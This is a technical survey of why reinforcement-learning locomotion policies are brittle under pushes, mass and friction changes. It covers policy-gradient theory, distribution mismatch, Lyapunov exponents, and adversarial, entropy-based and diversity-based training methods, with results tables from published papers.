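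A penalty on effort can reverse the ranking. If the reward also subtracted $20u^2$ per step, $k = 0.25$ would score slightly higher than $k = 1.2$, because it corrects the lean with gentler forces. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) gives a similar example with three heat sources, each with its own cooler. Each source warms by about 1 per cent per step and passes some heat to its neighbours, and cooling is heavily penalised. One method estimates the warming rates from data and computes the best policy for those estimates. If it slightly underestimates a rate, a source can appear to cool by itself, so the policy cools it too little. Recht found that this method often produced policies that failed to stabilise the true system. Optimising for the worst case within the estimate's margin of error helped considerably.

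That is a test by intervention, although on a linear system. *EPOpt* reports another on a simulated robot, the Hopper, where training with varied physics nearly doubled the average return over a range of bodies. Both results support the view that a policy optimised for one set of dynamics can have little margin for error.

### Training corrects only what the robot encounters

A linear policy has to use the same $k$ everywhere, so whatever it learns near zero also applies far from zero. A neural network doesn't have this restriction. Suppose a network has learned the rule

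$$u = \begin{cases} -1.2\,x & \text{if } |x| \le 0.01 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

From every training start, this policy behaves exactly like $k = 1.2$ and gets the same return. But if a push moves the robot to $x = 0.02$, the network does nothing, and the robot falls 22 steps later. A real network is unlikely to switch off so abruptly, but the training return does not depend on what it does in states that never occur in training.

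The formula for the policy gradient shows why more training from the same starts may not help. Let $V^\pi(\mu)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ when episodes start from the distribution $\mu$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. In the simplest case, where the policy has a separate probability for each action $a$ in each state $s$, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient as

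$$\frac{\partial V^\pi(\mu)}{\partial \pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d^\pi_\mu(s)\; Q^\pi(s,a)$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The weight $d^\pi_\mu(s)$ is the share of time the policy spends in $s$, with later steps again counting for less. The policy learns slowly in states it rarely visits, and the gradient is zero in states it never visits, however bad its actions there would be. Algorithms such as SAC also learn from stored data, so they can learn in states that earlier versions of the policy visited.

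Improvement in one state can nearly stop learning in another. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives an example with two states. The policy at first spends 80 per cent of its time in one state and 20 per cent in the other. As it learns to stay in the first state, the time it spends in the second falls to as little as one part in ten million. Learning in the second state almost stops, and the average reward stays flat for a long time. Similarly, a walker that gets better at avoiding stumbles gets less practice at recovering from them.

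A bad policy can have a tiny gradient. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for a chain of states with a reward only at the far end. By their bounds, in a chain of 602 states, a policy that picks the right action less than a quarter of the time has a gradient below $10^{-71}$, even though it falls at least 75 points short of the best possible value. The gradient is this small even when computed exactly, so collecting more data would not fix the problem.

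The best test of this cause is Lan and colleagues' relay experiment. When the policy practised from its own past states, the share of Humanoid takeovers that failed fell from 38 to 6 per cent, so a lack of practice was a cause of those failures.

The explanation based on neural networks is less certain. The hypothetical network above shows that arbitrary outputs could make a policy brittle, and failures from unfamiliar states fit this explanation, but a policy can also fail there for other reasons. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that both linear and RBF policies could be brittle. A linear policy can't follow one rule near its training data and an unrelated one elsewhere, so the flexibility of neural networks can't be the whole explanation.

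### What early termination removes

In the example, the robot can recover from any lean up to 5, but the episode ends at 1, so four-fifths of the recoverable range is missing from the training data. The return does penalise crossing the limit, since the robot earns nothing after the episode ends, but it contains no information about how to recover from beyond it.

Removing the rule would add little practice at recovery. With an untrained policy that applies no force, a robot that starts at 0.005 passes 1 after 30 steps and 5 after 38. In a 1,000-step episode, it would spend 8 steps between 1 and 5, then 962 steps in states from which no policy could recover. Peng and colleagues ended their characters' episodes at a fall for a similar reason. Once training has produced a good policy, the robot rarely passes 1, with or without the rule. To make a policy practise recovery, a designer has to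 start some episodes between 1 and 5 and let them continue.

The earlier experiments do not isolate the effect of termination. Rajeswaran and colleagues' walkers may have differed in more than the termination rule, and Peng and colleagues scored how well their policies imitated motions, not whether they could get up. Early termination by definition removes data about falls, but how much this contributes to brittleness is still an inference.

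### The distribution mismatch coefficient

Kakade and Langford proposed starting episodes from a more uniform distribution than the task's own, and worked out how much this could help. In their argument, the difference in return between a trained policy and an optimal one depends on the trained policy's mistakes in the states that the *optimal* policy visits. Training makes these mistakes small on average in the states that the *trained* policy visits, so the guarantee depends on how much the two sets of states overlap.

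Let $\mu$ be the distribution of starting states in training and $\rho$ the one in the test. The distribution mismatch coefficient is

$$C = \left\lVert \frac{d^{\pi^*}_\rho}{\mu} \right\rVert_\infty = \max_s \frac{d^{\pi^*}_\rho(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

For each state, the numerator is the share of time an optimal policy would spend there during the test, and the denominator is the probability that a training episode starts there. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios. Kakade and Langford then prove that

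$$J_\rho(\pi^*) - J_\rho(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; C$$

where $J_\rho$ is the discounted average reward per step from the test starts. The number $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on how much better the best action is than the policy's own behaviour, averaged over the states visited in training.

To apply this to the leaning robot, we can divide the range from about −1 to 1 into 201 boxes of width 0.01 and treat each box as a state. The middle box contains all the original starts. The optimal policy, $k = 1.2$, keeps the robot in that box if it starts there.

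| Training starts | Test starts | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| middle box | middle box | 1 |
| middle box | the box around 0.5 | infinite |
| all boxes equally often | any of the boxes | at most 201 |

*On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) gives the general rule behind the table. The coefficient is finite only if the training distribution covers every state in the other distribution. If training starts are uniform, the coefficient is at most the number of states.

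With narrow starts, the theory gives a strong guarantee for the original task and none for a start at 0.5, though the policy may still work from there. Training from the middle box could produce either the linear policy with $k = 1.2$, which works from 0.5, or the network that switches off beyond 0.01, which doesn't, and the coefficient is infinite in both cases.

Starting from a wide range of states doesn't ensure success on a real robot either. If each of Walker2d's 17 observations had only ten possible values, there would be $10^{17}$ states, and a bound that large is useless. Kakade and Langford therefore suggest using prior knowledge of where an optimal policy tends to go. *DeepMimic* did something similar by starting episodes partway through recorded movements.

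They also warn that training from a wider range of starting states can make a policy worse at the original task. One policy is optimal from every starting state, but a small class of policies may not include it. The best compromise within that class may do poorly from the usual start. The linear walker that learned to get up from the ground but walked less efficiently may be an example.

The natural policy gradient, which Rajeswaran and colleagues used, seems to avoid the coefficient. Agarwal and colleagues show that it needs at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ updates to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, however large the mismatch. This result assumes exact gradients and a separate set of parameters for every state. It also uses the same starts for training and evaluation and leaves out states that can't be reached from them, so it gives no guarantee for a robot placed elsewhere.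 When the policy class is too small to represent the best actions exactly, the paper's main bound includes the coefficient again.

None of these results covers a change of mass, because they all compare two policies under the same dynamics. A wide range of starting states may help indirectly with a new mass, as it did in the example by making the returns of $k = 0.25$ and $k = 1.2$ differ more, but the theory does not guarantee this.

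### Sudden drops after one update

The leaning robot's behavior depends only on $k/m$, so changing the mass has the same effect as changing the policy's weight. A robot with $k = 0.25$ and a mass of 1.3 leans exactly like one with $k = 0.19$ and a mass of 1. The return is almost flat for $k$ between 0.2 and 2.2 and drops sharply outside that range, and $k = 0.25$ is close to the edge. A single training update that lowered $k$ to 0.19 would make the robot fall.

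In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) looked for such edges around neural network policies. They took 600 policies from different stages of training with TD3, SAC and PPO. They applied 1,000 alternative updates to each policy, each computed from a different batch of data, and ran every updated policy from the same starting state. The simulator and the policies were deterministic, so any difference in return came from the update. Most of the experiments used the Brax simulator instead of MuJoCo, but tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite gave similar results.

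Policies with the same average return after an update differed greatly in how much that return varied. For some policies, up to about 10 per cent of single updates cut the return to less than half its usual value. In one pair of Hopper policies with similar returns, the stable one hopped upright, while the other leaned into a curved gait that was faster but more likely to fail.

Rahn and colleagues then compared successful and failed runs of policies that were one update away from the same original. The failed run usually earned rewards at almost the same rate as the successful one until the robot suddenly made a misstep. The misstep ended the episode in Walker2d, while in HalfCheetah it left the robot stuck in a state with little reward, though the robot sometimes recovered. The failed policies had not become worse at running in general, so the failure was hard to predict from their rewards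 before the misstep.

Rahn and colleagues trained new networks to copy the actions of TD3 policies, and on average the copies were about as sensitive to updates as the originals. On Walker2d, the copies' returns correlated with the originals' at 0.97, but their rates of sudden failure correlated at only 0.22. Two policies can therefore act similarly enough to score the same and still differ in how close they are to failing.

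Rahn and colleagues also tried to move policies out of unstable regions. Before accepting an update, their program tried many further updates from both the old and the new policy. It rejected the new policy if the average of its worst returns was too far below that of the old one. After 40 steps, this reduced sudden failures more than ordinary TD3 training did. The experiment shows that training can avoid unstable regions without giving up a high return. However, it measured stability under further updates, not under a push or a heavier torso. Rahn and colleagues conjecture that the same sensitivity could cause trouble when a policy moves from a simulator to a real robot. In Walker2d, unlike in the leaning robot, changing the policy's weights is not equivalent to changing the robot's mass.

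### Chaotic walkers

A different way to measure sensitivity is to leave the policy alone and move the robot slightly. The largest Lyapunov exponent gives the rate at which two almost identical states drift apart or come together:

$$\lVert \delta_t \rVert \approx e^{\lambda_1 t}\,\lVert \delta_0 \rVert$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the difference between the two states after $t$ steps, and $\lambda_1$ is the exponent. The relation holds over a long run if the initial difference is small enough. For the leaning robot, $\lambda_1$ is the logarithm of the factor in the table. With $k = 0.25$, it is −0.051 at a mass of 1, so differences shrink, and 0.008 at a mass of 1.3, so they grow. A negative exponent at the training mass therefore does not make a policy robust to a new mass, although an exponent close to zero is a sign of a small margin.

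A robot with many joints can have a positive Lyapunov exponent, meaning that small differences in its state grow over time, while its motion stays within a limited region. Such a system is chaotic, and nobody can predict its exact long-term motion from an approximate measurement of its state.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated these exponents for SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of the dynamics and trains its policy on futures that the model predicts. They trained each algorithm with three random seeds on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. All three algorithms produced chaotic motion on the walker and cheetah tasks. When no policy acted, the largest exponent was zero, so the chaos came from the interaction between the policy and the robot. For Dreamer V3 on Walker Walk, the exponent was 0.16 per step, so a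 tiny difference doubles about every four steps. In one test with SAC, changing the torso's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees visibly changed the rewards after 50 steps.

The Control Suite has neither narrow starts nor early termination, so these can't be necessary for this kind of sensitivity. But a policy can be chaotic without being brittle, since two walkers can put their feet down at quite different moments and both keep walking. Dreamer V3 averaged 949 out of a possible 1,000 on Walker Walk, so most of its chaotic walks scored well.

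Young and Pugeault tried to reduce the chaos by adding a penalty to Dreamer V3's training. From each state, the algorithm predicts three possible futures, and the penalty increases with how much they differ. The researchers trained without noise in the observations, then added noise to test whether the penalty had made the policies more robust.

| Task | Largest exponent: ordinary → with penalty | Return without noise: ordinary → with penalty | Effect of penalty under noise |
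|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 0.033 → −0.028 | 870 → 881 | – |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.025 → 0.023 | 979 → 971 | better |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.015 → 0.024 | 781 → 866 | better |
| Walker Stand | 0.169 → 0.065 | 973 → 962 | about the same |
| Walker Walk | 0.161 → 0.141 | 949 → 951 | better |
| Walker Run | 0.135 → 0.111 | 646 → 698 | better |
| Cheetah Run | 0.034 → 0.028 | 738 → 675 | about the same |

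The penalty helped in four of the six noisy tasks, but the change in exponent doesn't predict which ones. On Walker Stand, the exponent fell by more than half, but performance under noise hardly changed. On Cartpole Swingup, performance improved even though the exponent rose. The imagined futures can differ because the motion is chaotic or because the learned model is uncertain, so the penalty may help by keeping the robot in states that the model predicts well. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since each task had only three seeds. The experiment is good evidence that the penalty makes policies more tolerant of noisy observations, but weaker evidence that reducing chaos is the reason. It did not test changes in mass or friction.

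### Do the tasks reward the simulator's errors?

Recht suspects that the tasks are partly at fault because they have more to do with exploiting MuJoCo's approximations than with learning a reasonable way to walk. The equations for a legged robot change whenever a foot touches or leaves the ground, and a simulator can only approximate these contacts. A fast gait that depends on an error in that approximation could fail after a small change in the contact model, and it might never work on a physical robot.

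The strange gaits that random search found, and a Walker2d that averages more than 10 metres per second, fit this explanation. They also fit a simpler one, that the reward increases with speed and has no term for a natural gait. Hopping on one leg is odd but physically possible. Recht offers the first explanation as an opinion, without an experiment to separate the two. One test would be to retrain policies with a more accurate contact model and smaller timesteps. If the new policies could not reach the old speeds, the simulator's errors would be the likely reason for those speeds. Running an old policy in the new simulator would not be enough, because a brittle policy might fail after any change, even a correction.

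Recht also describes a controller that copes much better with errors in the physics. It uses a model of the robot to plan a short time ahead, carries out one step, observes the result and plans again. It keeps a simulated humanoid upright even when the model is poorly specified. Because it replans from the robot's current state, it does not need earlier training in that state. However, it needs a model and enough computing power to plan while the robot is moving, whereas a trained policy only has to evaluate a matrix or a network.

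## Does training against an adversary, or for varied behaviour, make a policy more robust?

Random pushes during training can reveal that a policy has little margin for error, as in the leaning robot, but few come at the worst moment. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained a second policy, the adversary, to find the most harmful pushes. The adversary applies forces to the robot and receives the negative of the robot's reward.

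### A second policy that pushes

Let $\pi$ be the robot's policy and $\nu$ the adversary. Both observe the state $s_t$. The first outputs motor commands $a_t$ and the second outputs forces $F_t$. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_\nu\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t, F_t)\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t),\quad F_t \sim \nu(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

Training looks for the policy with the highest return against whichever adversary hurts it most. An exact solution would take far too much computation, so the program alternates between two steps:

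1. It freezes the adversary, runs episodes in which both policies act, and improves the robot's policy by TRPO.
2. It freezes the robot's policy, runs new episodes, and improves the adversary in the same way.

Like EPOpt, this method concentrates training on bad cases, but it creates them with forces instead of unusual masses and friction. Pinto and colleagues chose where the forces act: on both feet of Walker2d, on Hopper's foot, and on HalfCheetah's torso and feet. Hopper's adversary learned to push sideways against the motion while the robot was in the air. When the foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed upward, which reduces friction.

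For each task, 50 policies were trained with an adversary and 50 without, all with the default physics. They were then tested with a different torso mass, different friction, or both. The results appear only as graphs, in which the policies trained with an adversary earned more reward for most combinations of mass and friction. Training with an adversary did not noticeably reduce performance in tests without disturbance. The best Walker2d policy scored 5,854 when trained with an adversary and 5,418 when trained without one, and the best HalfCheetah policy scored 5,444 and 5,093. On Hopper and Swimmer, the best scores from the two kinds of training differed by about one per cent.

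The baseline trained without added forces, so the experiment shows that training with them helped, but not that a learned adversary was better than random pushes of the same size.

### Why would resisting forces help with a new mass?

Cha and colleagues' equation treats a heavier body part as the original part with an extra torque. For a torso with extra mass $\Delta m$, the equivalent is an extra force

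$$F = \Delta m\,(g - a)$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $a$ is the torso's own acceleration. An extra kilogram pulls down with about 10 newtons while the torso moves steadily, and with more when the legs accelerate it upwards. If a policy can withstand every force up to 20 newtons at the torso, it can also withstand any extra mass whose force stays below 20 newtons.

The leaning robot shows how this helps and where it stops. When its mass rises from 1 to 1.3, a motor force $u$ has the effect of $u/1.3$, which is the same as $u$ minus a disturbance of $0.23u$. For the policy with $k = 0.25$, that disturbance never exceeds 0.058 within the permitted lean, so an adversary with a maximum force of 0.06 can imitate the heavier robot. These are the results against such an adversary, starting from a lean of 0.005:

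| | $k = 0.25$ | $k = 0.6$ | $k = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest lean | falls after 35 steps | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Return | below 35 | about 978 | about 996 |
| At mass 1.3, no adversary | falls | stays up | stays up |
| At mass 0.5, no adversary | stays up | stays up | falls |

With the adversary, the difference between $k = 0.25$ and $k = 1.2$ grows from 0.0002 points to more than 960. But $k = 1.2$ also does better than $k = 0.6$ against the adversary, even though $k = 0.6$ is the only one of the three that copes with both new masses. Halving the mass doubles the effect of the motor, and to imitate that, the adversary would have to push as hard as the motor does. A higher limit on its force would not help, because $k = 1.2$ gives the smallest worst-case lean for every limit up to 5/6, and above that the adversary can tip the robot over whatever the policy does.

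On a robot with many joints, the place where the force acts matters too. Extra torso mass pulls down on the torso, but Hopper's adversary pushes only on the foot. Many later methods have the adversary alter the motor commands, but no such change is equivalent to adding weight to the torso, because no motor pulls the torso directly downward.

### Adversaries that are too strong

Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the robot from doing its task. The designer therefore has to cap the force at a level high enough to give the robot practice with difficult pushes, but low enough that its actions still affect the outcome, since otherwise the policy has nothing to learn from.

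Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, illustrate the second problem with a small grid surrounded by lava. The policy has to find a hidden goal and loses a point for every step, up to 20 steps. If it steps into lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends. An ordinary adversary learns to put the goal in the lava. The policy then learns to jump in immediately, because it would lose more points by searching, and it continues to do this even when the goal is on dry land.

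Their remedy is to punish the adversary for impossible conditions. Let $\theta$ be a condition, $U(\pi, \theta)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ under it, and $\lambda$ a threshold that the designer sets. The robot's policy maximises the following score and the adversary minimises it:

$$U^\lambda(\pi, \theta) = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } \max_{\pi'} U(\pi', \theta) < \lambda \\ U(\pi, \theta) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

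Here $C$ is a large positive number, so the adversary gets a very bad score for choosing a $\theta$ for which even the best policy can't reach $\lambda$. Like this report's definition of brittleness, the rule ignores failures that every policy would share.

Lanier and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The adversary sets the probability distribution of a horizontal force that acts on the torso at every step. To find which of 121 distributions were feasible, the researchers trained seven policies on each alone. They measured every method's return under the worst feasible distribution. Training against an unrestricted adversary failed consistently. Domain randomisation, which here meant drawing the force distributions uniformly, did as well as the new method only at some thresholds, such as 600 on Hopper.

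The method removes the need to choose a force cap but requires choosing a threshold, which is also difficult. It also takes a lot of computation, because estimating the best possible return for each new condition during training requires training a separate policy on that condition. The test covered only forces, so it does not show whether training against feasible adversaries prepares a robot for a different mass.

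### One adversary or several

A policy can also learn to withstand only the adversary it trained against. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or south. If the wind in a given state always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north there. When the wind stops or changes direction, leaning north may make it fall.

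Researchers tested Hopper policies against adversaries from other training runs that differed only in their random seed. Policies trained against one adversary scored well against their own and very badly against the others. Policies trained against three adversaries, with one drawn at random for each episode, did well against all of them.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested changes in physics by scaling the torso's mass and the friction over a grid: 0.7 to 1.3 times the default for both on Hopper, and 0.5 to 1.5 for mass and 0.1 to 0.9 for friction on HalfCheetah and Ant. In a second test, they gave different parts of the body different friction. The table shows average returns over ten seeds. They trained all the policies with PPO, and the adversaries could raise or lower each motor command by up to 0.25. The researchers used this limit on every robot without tuning it for each task, but they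 chose other settings by performance on the grid.

| Robot and test | No adversary | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, grid | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, body parts | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah, grid | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| HalfCheetah, body parts | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
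| Ant, grid | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
| Ant, body parts | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

A single adversary made almost no difference on the grid, contrary to Pinto and colleagues' 2017 results. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the careful choice of where to push in the 2017 work may explain the discrepancy. Several adversaries helped a great deal on Hopper, somewhat on HalfCheetah and hardly at all on Ant. In the body-parts test, Hopper's return rose with up to three adversaries and generally declined beyond that. Each adversary gets less training when there are many.

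Domain randomisation had an advantage on the grid because it trained on exactly the ranges the grid covered, and it did best on Hopper and Ant. On HalfCheetah, it did far worse than a policy with no special training, because it had learned to run well at low friction at the expense of the rest of the range. When the training range for friction was changed to 0.5 to 1.5, it became the most robust method. The failure came from the choice of range, and a designer who can't test the robot under the new conditions may not notice a bad choice.

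On Hopper, training against three adversaries prepared the policy very well for some changes and barely at all for others, a difference that does not show up in the averages. In the body-parts test, its return was about 2,200 in five of the eight cases and about 600 in the other three, where a policy trained without an adversary scored about 560. Domain randomisation scored between 1,560 and 1,710 in every case.

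Averaging over all the adversaries also gives weak ones as much weight as strong ones. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, train only against the few that hurt the policy most. For the hardest test, they froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it. On a normalised scale, Walker2d scored 0.36 after training without an adversary, 0.34 with one, 0.34 with a population and 0.68 with the most harmful few. HalfCheetah scored 0.16, 0.19, 0.24 and 0.52, in the same order. Scores often varied widely between runs, but there is little sign that training against a single adversary protects these two robots even against another adversary.

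### Randomness as preparation

SAC rewards a policy for keeping its actions random, which might provide some of the same practice without a second policy. With an entropy coefficient $\alpha$, its objective is

$$J_{\text{ent}}(\pi; p, r) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}_\pi[a_t \mid s_t]\right]$$

where $p$ gives the probability of each next state and the entropy $\mathcal{H}_\pi$ measures how widely the policy spreads its actions. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that this objective gives a guarantee about altered dynamics. For $\alpha = 1$ and positive rewards,

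$$\min_{\tilde p \in \tilde{\mathcal{P}}(\pi)} J_{\text{ent}}(\pi; \tilde p, r)\ \ge\ T \exp\big(J_{\text{ent}}(\pi; p, \bar r)\big), \qquad \bar r = \tfrac{1}{T}\log r + \mathcal{H}[s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t]$$

The left side is the worst result over a set $\tilde{\mathcal{P}}(\pi)$ of altered dynamics. The right side involves only the original dynamics and a more pessimistic reward, $\bar r$, so training can raise it without simulating the alterations. Because of the logarithm, a drop in reward from 1 to 0.1 lowers $\bar r$ as much as a drop from 10 to 1. The second term favours states from which the next state is hard to predict, because those are harder for an adversary to exploit.

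The set contains dynamics that do not make the usual transitions too improbable, on average along the policy's path. Eysenbach and Levine show, for discrete actions, that the set's size $\varepsilon$ is at least the policy's entropy summed over the episode. A more random policy therefore has a guarantee against larger changes. In their example with linear dynamics and normally distributed noise, an adversary can shift every next state by $\beta$ as long as $\beta^2/2$ plus a constant does not exceed $\varepsilon$.

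The guarantee has little bearing on an ordinary SAC policy for Walker2d. SAC trains the policy on $r$, not $\log r$, so any guarantee is for a different reward, one that grows exponentially with $r$. The theorem also assumes that the next state has finite entropy, but MuJoCo is deterministic, so that entropy is minus infinity. A heavier torso would lead to next states that had zero probability under the original dynamics, and would make the original next states impossible. The theorem applies if the simulator has some noise, but a change of mass may still be too large to fall within the set of dynamics it covers.

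The experiments are more encouraging. When Eysenbach and Levine changed the robots' masses in the benchmark tasks of an earlier adversarial method, SAC with a large entropy coefficient did at least about as well as that method's two versions over five seeds. In another task, a robot arm pushed a puck to a goal, and they moved the puck after 20 steps. Policies trained with each coefficient succeeded when the puck wasn't moved, but only the one with the largest coefficient coped with the larger displacements. They also had an arm insert a peg into a hole and searched for the worst place to move the hole. Both SAC and a policy trained without an entropy bonus handled small shifts, only SAC handled shifts of 1.5 to 2 centimetres, and neither handled larger ones. The amount of randomness therefore matters, but common versions of SAC adjust it automatically to a target that wasn't chosen for robustness.

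### Several solutions to one task

A random policy mixes its solutions together. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, keep them apart so that the robot can switch to another when one stops working. Their method trains a single network with an additional input $z$, a label from 1 to 5 that stays the same throughout an episode. A second network, $q$, estimates the label from the states the robot visits. The reward becomes

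$$r(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\,\big[\log q(z \mid s_t) - \log p(z)\big]$$

where $p(z)$ is 1/5 and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. The term in brackets is zero when $q$ can do no better than chance, and $\log 5$, or about 1.6, when it identifies the label with certainty. The program pays this bonus only if the episode's return comes close to the best that ordinary SAC achieved. Without that condition, the labels could produce five distinctive ways of failing.

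In a changed environment, the robot tries each label for one episode and keeps the best. Kumar and colleagues tested HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper with an obstacle in the way, a force on one joint for about five steps, or motors that failed temporarily. Over three seeds, their method was at least as robust as SAC in every test. SAC with five labels and the same five trials, but no diversity bonus, did worse than their method. Pinto and colleagues' method beat ordinary SAC under applied forces and motor failures but did worse than SAC with an obstacle, which is consistent with its having trained against an adversary that can only push the robot.

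The table gives HalfCheetah's returns for each label under a force of increasing size. They are negative, and closer to zero is better.

| Force | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Label 4 | Label 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | **−72** |
| 300 | **−223** | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | **−284** | −1,196 | −670 |
| 900 | −1,249 | **−1,238** | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

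Label 5 was the best solution without a force but the second worst at a force of 300. Label 3 was the worst without a force but the best at 500. No solution worked at 900. A designer who kept only the solution that scored highest without a force would have discarded the one that did best at 500.

The method needs trials in the changed environment, so a walking robot may have to fall four times to find out which gait suits its new load. It doesn't help with an unexpected push. Kumar and colleagues' theory covers changes where the best policy for the new environment follows the same path there as in the original. A detour around an obstacle meets that condition. A heavier body moves differently under almost any policy, so the theory offers no guarantee for changes of mass.

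### Comparisons from 2025

Recent papers have mostly tried to make adversarial training less harmful. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the separate adversary with a network that predicts the return if every future action is altered by the worst small change. The method uses this prediction together with the ordinary one. The table shows average returns without disturbance, then under the strongest attack on the actions. The column for a separate adversary shows the better of two methods in each case.

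| Robot | TD3 | TD3 with random action noise | Separate adversary | Worst-case prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 5,330 / 2,130 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,887 / 778 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 11,167 / 2,902 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

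Nie and colleagues tuned the size of the training disturbance for each task, between 0.1 and 0.3. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the separate adversary stopped the robot from learning the task properly. On Walker2d and Hopper, it protected the policy about as well as random noise did, but random noise is much simpler and reduced ordinary return far less on Walker2d. This comparison with random noise was missing in 2017, although it covers disturbances to the actions and not changes in mass or friction.

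Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, varied the robots' physical properties, such as mass and friction, on four Control Suite tasks. UACER builds on QARL, which at first limits how well the adversary can choose its forces and then relaxes the limit. It adds a group of networks that predict return, averages their predictions, and adds a bonus when they disagree. The bonus shrinks as training goes on. In the graphs of these tests, UACER has the highest average return on every task.

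The paper's tables give numbers for two related measures. One is the average percentage drop in the sweep's return from one check during training to the next. On Walker Run, it was 3.4 per cent for SAC, 3.9 for Pinto and colleagues' method and 1.7 for UACER. On Cheetah Run, plain SAC was the steadiest, at 4.5 per cent, compared with 6.9 and 7.7. The other measure is the return against a new adversary trained on the finished policy, averaged over five seeds:

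| Task | Force limit | Pinto and colleagues' method | QARL | UACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup Sparse | 0.005 | 107 | 111 | 335 |
| Walker Run | 1.0 | 258 | 254 | 342 |
| Hopper Hop | 1.0 | 14 | 9 | 97 |
| Cheetah Run | 1.0 | 268 | 293 | 313 |

UACER and QARL use the same kind of adversary, so UACER's lead suggests that unstable training had held the older methods back. The table omits SAC because it has no adversary. But one can train an adversary against any finished policy, as Dong and colleagues did, and without SAC's score against such an adversary, the table can't show how much adversarial training helped. Wu and colleagues tuned the force limits for each environment, and the limit for the cartpole is 200 times smaller than the others. Someone with a new robot would have to find a suitable limit first.

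Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, combine the two approaches. They train on a set of simulators with different physical parameters and sample more often from those in which the policy is likely to do badly. A limit on how far the sampling weights can move from their starting values keeps the worst simulator from dominating training. A second network sets how pessimistic the predictions of future reward should be in each state, so training doesn't require applying disturbing forces to the robot.

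## Do simpler policies, or higher-scoring ones, withstand disturbance better?

Adversaries, entropy bonuses and sets of alternative gaits all complicate training. A simpler policy might protect against disturbance with less effort, since it has less freedom to behave oddly in states it never visited. "Simple" can mean that a policy has few parameters, is linear, or ignores the robot's state, and a policy can be simple in one of these ways without the others. For example, the linear Walker2d policy has about a hundred weights and reacts to everything it observes, while a policy that plays back a fixed rhythm may have a dozen parameters and ignores the robot's state.

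If high scores came at the expense of robustness, researchers who pick policies by score would be picking the brittle ones. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) examined both network size and training score in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

### Noise, wind and changed bodies

They trained neural networks on five MuJoCo tasks: Walker2d, Hopper, HalfCheetah, and a cart that has to balance either one pole or two linked poles. Each setting had 12 training runs of four million steps, and each finished policy ran 20 test episodes per condition. The tests used four kinds of disturbance:

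- Observation noise adds a random error to everything the policy observes, at every step.
- Action noise adds a random error to every motor command.
- Environment noise redraws the physical parameters at every step.
- New physics draws the parameters once per episode and then keeps them fixed.

The parameters are mass, friction, gravity and a horizontal wind for Walker2d and Hopper; mass, friction and gravity for HalfCheetah; and the masses of the cart and poles for the other two tasks. A number $\sigma$ sets the size of the disturbance.

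The table shows average returns for Walker2d policies trained with PPO. One group trained without disturbance, and the others trained with the disturbance in question at $\sigma = 0.2$. The first group scored about 3,700 when tested without disturbance.

| Disturbance in the test | $\sigma$ | Ordinary training | Training with the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | 0.2 | 2,522 | 3,036 |
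| Observation noise | 0.4 | 938 | 1,304 |
| Action noise | 0.2 | 2,096 | 3,044 |
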